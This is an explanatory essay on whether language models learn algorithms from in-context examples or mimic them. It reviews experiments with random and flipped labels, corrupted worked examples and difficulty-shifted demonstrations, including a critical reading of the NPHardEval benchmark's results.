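# Do language models learn an algorithm from worked examples, or copy the pattern of the solutions?

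## What would it mean to learn an algorithm from examples in a prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from instructions or solved examples in its input, with no change to the model itself. For example, a user types three addition problems with their answers, then a fourth without one, and the model supplies the missing answer. How models do this has been in dispute since 2020. The model may have worked out the procedure behind the examples, matched them to a procedure it already had from training, or copied the form of the solutions closely enough to get the right answer. When the new problem resembles the examples, the answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, though for many everyday uses it doesn't matter. A problem that differs from the examples can be more informative, because a copied pattern may give a wrong answer where a procedure would still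 work.

### Models, prompts and demonstrations

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model writes by repeatedly adding a likely token to the text and computing the likelihoods again. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training, while the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights. The weights normally stay fixed after training. The text that a user gives the model is called the prompt.

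A demonstration is a problem shown in the prompt with its answer. If it also shows the steps, it is a worked example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, popularised the term in-context learning. It compared the model's scores when given as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt (typically 10 to 100), one demonstration, or only an instruction in words. Later work relies on this comparison. The score with no demonstrations is the zero-shot baseline. Without it, we can't tell whether a model that scores well after twenty examples would have scored as well without them.

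Chain of thought refers to the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a model asked for the average of 2, 4 and 9. If the model has seen only a similar question and its answer, it replies 7. After a worked example, it writes that the numbers sum to 15, that there are three of them, and that 15/3 = 5. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next, so it can use the results of earlier steps in later ones. The steps are weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because, as Xiao and Zhu warn, they need not match the computation inside the model.

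### Functions and algorithms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that reaches the right answer for every instance of a task, whatever its size, whereas a function only specifies which answer goes with each input. *The Lambda Calculus* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) draws a similar contrast between functions as rules of computation and functions as sets of ordered pairs. For example, addition can be described as an infinite list of pairs, in which (2, 3) goes with 5 and (23, 14) goes with 37, or as the short routine children learn at school.

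The neuroscientist David Marr illustrated this in 1982 with a cash register, an example explained in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes. One level of description is the theory of addition, which includes the rules that adding zero changes nothing and that order does not matter. Another is the routine, which adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. The lowest level is the wires and transistors. A different register could count upwards one unit at a time and print the same totals, so a customer could not tell from the receipts which machine had printed them.

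A bare demonstration gives only a problem and its answer. A worked example also includes some steps of the algorithm, but only the ones that problem needed.

The cash registers agree on every sum, but a shortcut often doesn't match the full procedure on every input. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several ways to choose the option with the highest expected value, including a rule of thumb that takes whichever option has the highest payoff in the most likely outcome. That rule matches the full calculation in many cases but goes wrong when an unlikely outcome carries a very large payoff, so it computes a different function that overlaps with the intended one. A model's shortcut can likewise be right on every input an experimenter tried and wrong on others.

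### Three sums without a carry

Suppose a prompt contains three demonstrations: 23 + 14 = 37, 41 + 26 = 67 and 52 + 35 = 87. No column adds up to more than 9, so at least three rules fit all of them. One is ordinary addition. Another adds each column and writes the sums side by side. A third adds each column and keeps only the last digit of each sum, dropping any carry. The three rules may or may not give the same answer to a fourth problem.

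| Rule | 23 + 14 | 234 + 152 | 58 + 27 | 58 + 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 37 | 386 | 85 | 125 |
| Column sums side by side | 37 | 386 | 715 | 1115 |
| Drop every carry | 37 | 386 | 75 | 15 |

Three carry-free sums fit all three rules equally well, and a thousand would too. One problem with a carry distinguishes these rules, but no single problem can expose every shortcut. For example, a fourth rule might carry only when the two digits in the column to the right add up to at least 10, ignoring anything carried into that column. It gets 58 + 67 right, but on the harder problem 457 + 248 it gives 605 instead of 705, because the tens digits add up to only 9 and the rule misses the 1 carried from the units.

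Showing the steps in an example reduces the number of rules that fit it, but more than one can still fit. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) discuss 182 + 376 with its carries written out. The units, 2 and 6, produce no carry, and the tens, 8 and 7, produce a carry of 1. The intended rule is that a sum above 9 carries, but the example fits equally well with a rule about even digits or a rule that the second column always carries. A reader who already knows addition is unlikely to notice the ambiguity. To address it, Zhou and colleagues wrote the reason for each carry into the prompt.

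Brown and colleagues found dropped carries among GPT-3's wrong answers and took them as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling answers from a memorised table. They also searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Both observations are evidence against memorisation, but they don't show whether the model had the full procedure and executed it badly or had a procedure with no reliable carry.

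Experimenters can deliberately choose demonstrations that fit more than one rule, as Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did for text classification in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with arithmetic. Its demonstrations are correct, but their answers also run 1, 2, 3: 8 − 7, then 1 + 1, then 192 − 189. The next problem is 68 − 60, where continuing the count gives 4 and subtracting gives 8. Wen, Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on published snapshots of OLMo3-32B from different points in its training. The model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while scores on ordinary test sets held steady across training. Because the snapshots are unfinished models, these swings are little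 guide to how often a released model would do the same. They do show that one model can have both responses available, and that a small amount of further training can change which one it favors.

### Three accounts of a right answer

A model given worked examples in a prompt might use them in one of three ways. It might infer from them a procedure it did not have before, and apply it. It might recognise a procedure it had already learned in training, using the examples to identify the right one. Or it might mimic the solutions, reproducing their form or steps without any procedure that works beyond problems like those shown.

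*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning, which correspond roughly to recognition and inference. Task recognition means identifying the task from the problems and answers, regardless of how they are paired, and then applying what the model learned in training. A model can recognize the task from a prompt full of film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", even if the labels are shuffled. Task learning means learning a new mapping from how the problems and answers are paired. Inferring an algorithm requires more than this, because a model could learn to label good reviews "#" and bad ones "%" without inferring a step-by-step procedure.

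The word "learning" has been ambiguous from the start. Brown and colleagues said explicitly that their use of the term left open whether the model learns a task afresh or recognises one from training, but *The Prompt Report* (2024) observes that practitioners often use it for cases where a model seems to learn something new. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) separates a strict sense, capturing which answer goes with which input, from a broad one that also counts adapting to the format and the range of possible answers, which a model can do without learning that pairing. A model can also both recognise and learn, for example by recognising the arithmetic from training and taking the layout from the demonstrations. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces recognition and learning to separate components inside the model.

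Suppose a model sees the three carry-free addition demonstrations and answers 125. No demonstration contained a carry, so the model must have learned carrying elsewhere, and any model trained on the web has already seen addition. The correct answer is evidence against the two shortcuts in the table, but it doesn't show that the examples did more than indicate the task. An answer of 15 is ambiguous. The steps that produce it fail on ordinary sums with carries, which suggests mimicry, but they are also a correct algorithm for a different function, carry-free addition, which code clerks used to encipher numbers by hand. Someone who had never seen "+" could infer that function from the three demonstrations without any mistake in reasoning. To credit the examples with teaching a procedure, we need a task that the model cannot already do and demonstrations that together show every operation the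 task needs.

The accounts come apart more clearly when an experimenter changes the demonstrations and watches the score.

| Change to the demonstrations | If the model infers | If the model recognises | If the model mimics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt them | Answers follow the corrupted rule | Little change while the task stays identifiable | Copied steps carry the errors over; copied layout does not |
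| Remove them | Large drop on an unfamiliar task | Little or no drop if the question identifies the task | Large drop, with nothing left to copy |
| Make them easier than the problem | Score holds if they show every operation needed | Score stays near the model's usual level for that problem | Drop, with errors shaped like the demonstrations |
| Make them harder than the problem | Score holds | Score holds | Possible drop, with superfluous steps |

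Corrupting the demonstrations works best for telling whether a model infers a procedure from the prompt or recognizes one it learned in training. If every demonstration drops its carries and the model then gives 58 + 67 as 15 instead of 125, it has followed the prompt against its training. This result does not show whether the model inferred the procedure or copied the steps, because a model that copies steps would copy wrong ones too.

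A drop in accuracy when examples are removed from a prompt doesn't necessarily show that the model learned the algorithm from them. Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to recover words with random punctuation or spaces inserted between the letters. It scored 8% with only an instruction, 45% with one demonstration and 67% with many. They concluded that the model appeared to learn the task from the prompt, since such an artificial task was unlikely to occur in its training data. That is a fair argument, but an instruction can also fail to convey what the user wants, and they acknowledged that working without examples is sometimes "unfairly hard" even for people. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 4%, 14% and 25.5% under the same three conditions. Brown and colleagues were more guarded about this result, saying the demonstrations might be helping the model adapt to the task or merely recognise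 it.

The last two rows describe a difficulty shift, where the problem is harder or easier than the demonstrations. *NPHardEval* (2023), a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles, used this shift to separate "learning" from "mimicking". Copying can fail even when the problem is easier. For example, after three sums that all carry, a model that copies the carry along with everything else will answer 47 to 23 + 14, instead of 37.

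### What makes one problem harder than another

Length is the usual measure, and a natural one for addition. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated sums with answers of up to five digits, tested on answers of up to nineteen, and treated anything longer than the demonstrations as out-of-distribution, or outside the range the prompt covered. They reasoned that a correctly executed algorithm does not depend on the particular input, so its accuracy should hold on longer sums. In 2020, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 100% on two-digit addition to 80% on three digits, about 25% on four and under 10% on five. But length alone can miss whether a sum distinguishes between the rules. In the table of sums, 234 + 152 is longer than any of the demonstrations, yet every rule gets it right, while 58 + 27 is no longer than they are and the rules give three different answers.

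The number of steps grows with input length at very different rates for different tasks. Adding two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n steps, and multiplying them digit by digit takes about n², so going from three digits to six doubles the work of addition and quadruples the work of multiplication. *NPHardEval* includes tasks that differ even more. When finding a number in a sorted list by repeated halving, doubling the list adds only one step. Edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another, takes work proportional to the product of the two lengths, so doubling both strings quadruples the work.

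Other problems are hard because they have many candidate solutions. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Five cities allow 12 different round trips, and ten allow 181,440. Stating a route takes hardly more work for ten cities than for five, and the difficulty lies in ruling out the alternatives. A demonstration that gives only the shortest route doesn't show how to rule out the others, so a solver can copy the form of the answer perfectly without having a method for finding it.

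A problem can also be hard because it needs an operation that easier ones don't, such as carrying. Zhou and colleagues illustrate a subtler case with the subtractions 543 − 250 = 293 and 43 − 250 = −207. The units digits are 3 and 0 in both problems, but the first answer ends in 3 and the second in 7, because how to treat each column depends on which whole number is larger. Someone who had seen only the first kind of problem would have no reason to check which number is larger. A failure here may reflect what the demonstrations left out, whereas a failure on a longer sum, after demonstrations that included carries, points to how the model understood or executed the procedure.

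We can't tell from any of these measures what is hard for a language model in particular. Zhou and colleagues found that their model did worse on the same sums when the procedure required it to pick out a digit at a changing position than when it could always take the last one. GPT-3 could remove inserted punctuation from two words in three, but it recovered fewer than one in a hundred words spelled backwards. Reversing a word is easy for a person with a pencil, but GPT-3 received text in tokens averaging about 0.7 of a word, so it first had to work out which letters the tokens contained.

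## Do the examples have to be correct?

The examples often don't have to be correct. In 2022 researchers began putting wrong answers, and then wrong reasoning, into the examples in a prompt, and scores fell much less than they had expected. A model that does as well with bad examples as with good ones is very unlikely to have learned the task from them. But similar experiments with other tasks, larger models or other kinds of error have produced large drops, and we can't determine how a model uses its examples from either result alone.

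### Random labels

The best-known of these experiments is in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, by Min and colleagues. They tested a model on new items under three conditions: with 16 demonstrations that had the right answers, or labels; with 16 whose labels were each picked at random from the permitted ones; and with no demonstrations. When a task has only two labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, so together they don't show which label goes with which text. The 26 datasets covered 16 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or spotting hate speech, and 10 multiple-choice tasks.

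The 12 models in the experiment are six language models, the smallest with 774 million weights and the largest GPT-3, each run in two ways. The direct method chooses the label that is most probable given the text, while the channel method chooses the label that makes the text most probable.

Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly every model. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

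Min and colleagues then made every label wrong on nine of the datasets. MetaICL, a small model trained further to use demonstrations, kept 92% of its improvement over the zero-shot baseline in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its improvement in multiple choice. Its classification score dropped by nearly 10% but was still higher than with no demonstrations.

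If the labels weren't doing the work, something else in the examples was. To find out what, the researchers spoiled other parts of the demonstrations:

- **The texts.** Random sentences from an unrelated source, in place of texts from the task, cost 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried.
- **The label names.** Random English words in place of "positive" and "negative" cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method. They cost at most 2 with the channel method, where the model never has to produce a label.
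- **The pairing.** A list of texts without labels, or of labels without texts, was about as useless as no demonstrations, and sometimes worse.

Combining two of these changes gave the oddest result. When the examples paired unrelated sentences with random labels, MetaICL under the direct method still kept 95% of its gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice. For that model, a prompt that got only the layout and the list of possible answers right still gave most of the benefit of a good one.

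Min and colleagues concluded that their models were not learning new tasks from the prompt, in the strict sense of learning which answer goes with which input. The association between a glowing review and the word "positive" must have come from training. They therefore predicted that in-context learning might fail on any task whose mapping the model doesn't already have. They tested established natural-language benchmarks, and expected that artificial tasks might depend more on correct labels. There were also exceptions to their average results, the largest being a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a financial sentiment dataset.

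### When wrong labels do damage

The exceptions turned out to be common. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, ran a similar experiment on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. The slope was as high as 0.309, which corresponds to a drop of about 31 points in accuracy when the labels go from all right to all wrong. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy fell by as much as 80 points.

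Both sets of results can be right, partly because the methods differed. Yoo and colleagues scored by accuracy and mostly used the direct method, and they found that the channel method makes a model less sensitive to labels. The size of the label effect also depends on what it is compared with. They proposed dividing the points lost by going from right labels to random ones by the points gained by going from no demonstrations to right labels. Suppose a model scores 40 with no demonstrations, 70 with random labels and 80 with right ones. The loss of 10 is small compared with the gain of 40, and the ratio is 0.25. If the same model had scored 65 with no demonstrations, the ratio would be 0.67, and we would say that most of the benefit came from correct labels. Zero-shot scores in 2022 were often very low, so the effect of the labels looked small compared with the total gain from demonstrations.

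The more important explanation is that a model scoring near chance with correct examples can't score much lower with incorrect ones. On the datasets where Yoo and colleagues found a slope under 0.1, the models struggled to beat random guessing even with perfect demonstrations. Min and colleagues had noted that several of their models, under the direct method, did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so this probably explains some of the flatness in their averages.

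Yoo and colleagues also found that label imbalance inflates their slope. In some of their datasets, one label is much more common than the others, so corrupting the labels also changes how often each one appears in the prompt, and a model may be following those proportions. When they balanced the labels in those datasets, the slope shrank but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

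A more basic problem with random labels is that they contain no rule, so continuing to give the normal answers may be the most sensible response. Flipped labels are a better test. If every good review is labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive", the demonstrations follow a consistent rule that is the opposite of what the model learned in training.

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models 16 demonstrations per label, flipped a growing share of the labels, and scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Perfectly reversing its answers would have brought its accuracy to about 10%, so the model was following the demonstrations most of the time, even though they contradicted what it had learned about the words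 in training. The accuracy of small models hardly changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model only dropped to about chance.

The same researchers then replaced the category labels with meaningless ones, "foo" and "bar". Nothing in training links "foo" to bad reviews, so the model has to get the mapping from the prompt. The change reduced accuracy a lot in small models but very little in large ones. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance at 8 billion and 62 billion weights and well above it at 540 billion. So the prediction that in-context learning would fail on unfamiliar mappings was too pessimistic, at least for the large models of the time. But the mapping only gave a new name to a category the model already had.

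Whether a model follows flipped labels also depends on how developers trained it. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training on tasks phrased as instructions. At 8 billion weights, it was better than plain PaLM at learning a new mapping, beating it by 9.6 points when the labels were meaningless. Yet with flipped labels, Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance, as it would if the model followed them, while plain PaLM's fell as low as 31%. A model can be good at learning new mappings and still not follow one that contradicts its earlier training, so a model that does not follow the examples may still be able to.

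### Newer models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. On film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.4% with no demonstrations, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, and gives as the main evidence a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. Because the two labels always differ, the rate would be zero for any model, so it is not evidence for the conclusion.

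The accuracies support a weaker claim. About half of the model's answers on film reviews followed the flipped labels, so it wasn't consistently following either the old rule or the new one. The loss on sentiment tasks was also 5 to 10 points with one demonstration and more than 40 with eight, and eight may be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model came to follow flipped labels on financial sentiment, but only after many more demonstrations than it needed to take on a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights improved on some flipped-label tasks. However, a model that starts out giving normal answers scores very low on a flipped task, so it can improve a lot without mastering the task.

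One of Krishna Kumar's results clearly replicates the 2022 finding. When Llama-3.1-8B had to decide whether two questions were duplicates, it scored 40.6% with no demonstrations, 78.4% with correct ones and 71.6% with ones whose answers were all flipped. The flipped demonstrations still raised accuracy by 31 points, presumably because they showed the model what kind of answer to give.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how models classify human-labelled political texts when the labels conflict with their written definitions. The researchers swapped definitions between labels, so that "march" might be defined as a rally. Without demonstrations, the open model Mistral-7B mostly ignored the swap. On news reports of protests, it gave the label that fitted the new definitions 10.75% of the time and the original label 55.8% of the time. It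 followed the new definitions substantially more often when the demonstrations were relabelled to match them, so demonstrations could change this model's answers where written definitions alone mostly did not.

A model can depend heavily on the labels in its examples without working out a rule from them, because it may be doing little more than looking up the nearest match. Mishra and colleagues chose demonstrations by their similarity to the text being labeled, which raised scores a good deal on two of their three datasets. They also tried a method with no language model, which took the most common label among the same similar examples. It recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement.

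*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) includes a task that is closer to arithmetic. A question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. A prompt might contain 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and then ask for 6 ? 3. Three of these demonstrations are additions, and the experimenters deliberately included one subtraction, 7 ? 2 = 5.

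Without demonstrations, the four models scored between 32% and 42%, about the same as guessing among three operations. With four correct demonstrations, they scored between 83% and 99%. So on this task, unlike in sentiment analysis, the models need the answers in the examples. Across this task and another with invented words, a single corrupted demonstration lowered scores by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Scores still fell when the corrupted demonstration appeared alongside seven correct ones.

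The errors also tended to follow the planted example. When it turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B gave the planted operation's answer 81% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B did so 71% of the time. There are only two wrong operations, so a model choosing between them at random would pick the planted one about half the time. Both rates are far enough above half to show that the models were using the bad example, but they don't show whether the models had inferred a rule from it or were relying on one example that happened to stand out.

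These newer results all come from open models, most of them small, so they don't show that one wrong sum in eight would make the strongest models of late 2026 less accurate.

### Wrong steps

A worked example, unlike a one-word label, contains reasoning that could in principle teach a method. Does that reasoning have to be correct?

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) tested this mainly on a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, the model solved 10.11% of problems after demonstrations with answers only and 27.37% after correct worked examples. It solved 24.39% when the worked examples contained false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, and 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers. When the examples contained only the equations, it solved 10.01%, about the same as with answers only.

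Wrong facts about dates did almost no harm, but wrong facts about sports sharply lowered accuracy on a task where the model had to say whether a sentence like "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The worked examples named the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to, and answered yes if the two matched. The model scored 93.67% with correct steps, 71.08% with no steps, and 46.02% with steps that named the wrong sport. This is likely because matching the two sports is the entire procedure, so when the examples name the wrong sport, the match no longer leads to the answer. In a word problem, the model can still do its own sums correctly after seeing a false sum in an example.

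*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) went further, using examples whose reasoning made no sense from start to finish. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The final answer is still correct in seven of the eight arithmetic examples.

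They also tried solutions with the parts in jumbled order, and solutions about people, objects and numbers that weren't in the question. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Jumbled steps | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
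| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the result as invalid steps keeping 80% to 90% of the performance. For text-davinci-002, that is a fair description of the ratio between the two scores (39.5 with invalid steps and 48.5 with valid ones), but both scores include problems that the model could solve without seeing any steps. Valid steps added 33 points and invalid steps added 24, which is still most of the benefit (about 73%). The loss from using invalid steps was about the same on problems that needed few steps as on problems that needed many.

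Unrelated steps, however, made text-davinci-002 do worse than demonstrations with no steps. When the researchers read 20 of the resulting solutions, 15 had strayed from the question, often to stock subjects like cats and dogs or passengers and buses. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh likewise found that the more random the text of the steps was, the worse the model did. For these models, a worked example had to be about its own question and go in a sensible order.

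The Flan-PaLM column shows what happens when a model has already been trained on arithmetic problems with written-out solutions. None of the researchers' changes to the steps made any difference, and even unrelated steps tripled its score compared with answers only. The examples seem to have helped only by prompting the model to write out its working. Leading models now solve GSM8K easily without any examples, so a repeat of this experiment on them would leave little room for examples to improve their scores.

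A solution labeled "wrong" may be only partly wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025), which studies models trained on solutions with wrong final answers rather than prompted with them, points out that such solutions mix correct and incorrect steps. A long solution can go wrong at one step and still contain many good ones for the model to learn from. Anyone who reports that a model learned from incorrect reasoning should therefore say how much of the reasoning was incorrect.

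The position of the error also matters. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test in which a small model received a chain of reasoning for the question it had to answer. Its accuracy was 82% with the chain intact, 83% when the experimenters corrupted the second-to-last step, and 29% when they corrupted the last step, which stated the answer. The model was mostly copying the stated answer. Worked examples solve other problems, so they don't state the answer to the question being asked, and these figures don't carry over to them. But if an experimenter corrupts both the steps and the final answers in worked examples, a drop in accuracy may be due to either.

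Correct steps can also do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that worked examples sometimes hurt reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When an example shares wording with the new question, the model may copy its steps and its conclusion. In the paper's illustration, a worked example about the digits 1 to 8 splits them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then writes, in answer to a question about divisibility by 22, that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18.

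The copied claim is true if the number uses each digit once. The digits sum to 36, and the two position sums must differ by a multiple of 11. Their difference must be even because the total is even. It can't be 22, because four of the digits would then have to add up to 29, and they can reach at most 26. So the sums are equal. The model copied the claim without the reason for it, and since a copied step can be correct, judging mimicry from answers alone is risky.

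### What this says about mimicry

The experiments on steps suggest that the model does more than copy how the examples look, even when the examples are wrong. If text-davinci-002 had been copying the reasoning in its prompt, it would have produced nonsense like the chocolates solution. Wang and colleagues read its output and found that when it reached the right answer, it nearly always did so by valid steps, quite unlike those in the demonstrations. It recognized the task and supplied the arithmetic itself, while copying the layout from the examples.

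Wang and colleagues also offer a less flattering interpretation. Taken literally, the task in their demonstrations was to write invalid reasoning, and the model failed to learn it. A model that relies so heavily on what it already knows may also overlook unusual instructions in a prompt.

A model that labels sentiment correctly after seeing randomly labeled examples didn't need the mapping in those examples, but it might still be able to learn one. Similarly, someone who can already add will get the right total after reading a page of incorrect sums, and we wouldn't infer that they can't learn a new rule from examples. To find out whether they can, we would have to try a rule they didn't know. Experimenters did something like this with "foo" and "bar" as labels, and large models learned the mapping.

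I doubt that the classification results imply much about whether models learn algorithms. A label has no parts, so there are no steps in it to learn or copy. The possible labels are the same for a short text and a long one, so the task doesn't test whether a method still works on larger problems. Random labels in a two-way choice are right half the time, while random numbers in place of sums would almost never be right. Errors also don't spread within a label the way a wrong carry in a long addition spoils the columns after it. Min and colleagues left open whether their finding extends to tasks where the model has to write out an answer. They pointed out that the experiment is hard to set up there, because the wrong outputs would have to look like right ones.

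The experiments on steps are more relevant, but they don't test whether a model learns an algorithm either. Each word problem needs a different plan, built from arithmetic the model can already do. Wang and colleagues left out more mechanical tasks, such as joining the last letters of a list of words, because every step has the same form, which left too little to vary. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh did include sorting, and the model scored no lower with false steps (64.8%) than with true ones (60.6%). But their worked examples for sorting only wrote out the finished order, 1 < 2 and so on up to 9, without showing how to reach it, so they contained no procedure to corrupt.

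A better test would use a procedure that the model doesn't already know and corrupt it the same way in every example, so that following the faulty version leads to a predictable wrong answer. The test with the question mark has predictable wrong answers, but the model already knows addition, subtraction and multiplication, and only has to learn which one the question mark stands for.

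## How does changing the difficulty of the examples test for mimicry?

Researchers can also test for mimicry by giving correct examples that are easier or harder than the question. *NPHardEval*, a December 2023 benchmark of algorithmic puzzles, applied this test to twelve models. It concluded that closed models such as GPT-4 Turbo had learned from their examples, while open models such as Yi-34b tended to mimic them. Its own tables support little of this, because GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from the examples, the grading program could not read many of the open models' answers, and the prompts with easier examples also used a harder set of questions.

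### The design

The benchmark has nine tasks, with ten questions at each of ten difficulty levels. The experiment on examples used only two of them. In sorted array search, the model finds where a given number would stand once a list is in order. In edit distance, it counts the changes between two strings. For example, turning "cef" into "ccb" takes two changes, e to c and f to b. Higher levels have longer inputs.

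Each prompt contained five examples, all at the question's level, all one to five levels easier, or all one to five levels harder. The researchers reasoned that a task needs the same skill at every level, so a model that had learned the skill should improve consistently whatever the difficulty of the examples. If a model improved only from examples at least as hard as the question, they would say it was recognising and applying patterns. If it improved only from examples at exactly the question's level, they would say it was replicating the process in the prompt.

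They scored the answers by weighted accuracy, in which A₁ is the share of level 1 questions the model got right, A₂ the share at level 2, and so on:

(1 × A₁ + 2 × A₂ + … + 10 × A₁₀) / 55

A question at level 10 therefore counts ten times as much as one at level 1. A model that solved every question up to level 5 and none above it would score 15/55, or 0.27, despite getting half the questions right.

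The researchers reported that the closed models' scores varied little with the difficulty of the examples, and took this as a sign of learning. They also reported that Yi-34b and Mistral-7b generalised well from harder examples but badly from easier ones, and that no open model learned consistently from both. But the hypothesis was that a model that learns will improve by a similar amount from examples of any difficulty. Steady scores alone don't show improvement, because a model that ignores its examples will also have them.

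### Scores that had no room to rise

The table gives weighted accuracy on sorted array search for four of the models. The percentages in brackets are the rates of parse failures, which are answers the grading program could not read and counted as wrong.

| Examples | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2 | Yi-34b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 (0%) | 0.445 (26%) | 0.620 (33%) | 0.149 (7%) |
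| Five levels easier | 0.978 (0%) | 0.685 (6%) | 0.065 (94%) | 0.043 (48%) |
| One level easier | 0.987 (0%) | 0.770 (4.4%) | 0.048 (91.1%) | 0.085 (62.2%) |
| Same level | 0.984 (0%) | 0.671 (6%) | 0.598 (30%) | 0.413 (38%) |
| One level harder | 0.991 (0%) | 0.580 (4%) | 0.593 (29%) | 0.386 (42%) |
| Five levels harder | 1.000 (0%) | 0.671 (5%) | 0.167 (68%) | 0.356 (44%) |

GPT-4 Turbo answered every question correctly with no examples, so its flat scores with examples can't show that it learned anything from the prompt. It had plenty of room to improve on edit distance, but it scored 0.536 with no examples and 0.518 with examples of the same difficulty as the questions. Its best score with any examples was 0.556. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.942 on array search without examples and did slightly worse with every kind of example.

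Among the closed models, PaLM 2 gives better evidence of learning. Its score on array search rose from 0.416 with no examples to 0.660 with examples as hard as the question. Parse failures fell only from 11% to 2%, which is probably too small a change to explain the whole gain. But PaLM 2 scored 0.455 when the examples were one level harder than the question and 0.656 when they were two levels harder, a pattern that neither learning nor mimicry predicts.

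### Answers that the grader could not read

In the benchmark, models had to put their reasoning and final answer in separate pairs of tags, with the answer in a fixed form. A model could solve the problem and still get no credit because it left out a tag. Examples can help a model follow this format even if they teach it nothing about the task.

Fewer unreadable answers seem to account for a good part of Claude 2's improvement on array search. With no examples, 26% of its answers were unreadable, compared with between 2% and 7.5% with examples. Dividing each score by the share of readable answers estimates how well the model did when the program could read its answer. The result is about 0.60 with no examples and 0.71 with examples at the same level, so roughly half of the original gain of 0.226 remains. This estimate is rough because a model may produce more unreadable answers on hard questions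 than on easy ones.

Parse failures make Yi-34b's drop in score weak evidence of mimicry. Its score fell from 0.598 with examples at the same level to 0.048 with examples one level easier. Over the same change, its parse failures rose from 30% to 91.1%, leaving only eight readable answers out of 90.

With examples five levels easier, three of the 50 answers were readable, and all three must have been correct. The score of 0.065 corresponds to 26 points out of a possible 400, and two correct answers could earn at most 20, since a question at the top level is worth 10. The same calculation for examples four levels easier shows that all five readable answers were correct. The tables don't show what the unreadable answers contained. Yi-34b may have made mistakes in them, or it may have found the right position and written it in the wrong form.

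Parse failures explain less of Mistral-7b's results. Its score on array search was 0.149 with no examples, 0.413 with examples at the same level and 0.085 with examples one level easier. After the same rough correction, these become 0.16, 0.67 and 0.22. So Mistral-7b did seem to gain a lot from examples as hard as the question and very little from slightly easier ones, as the researchers said.

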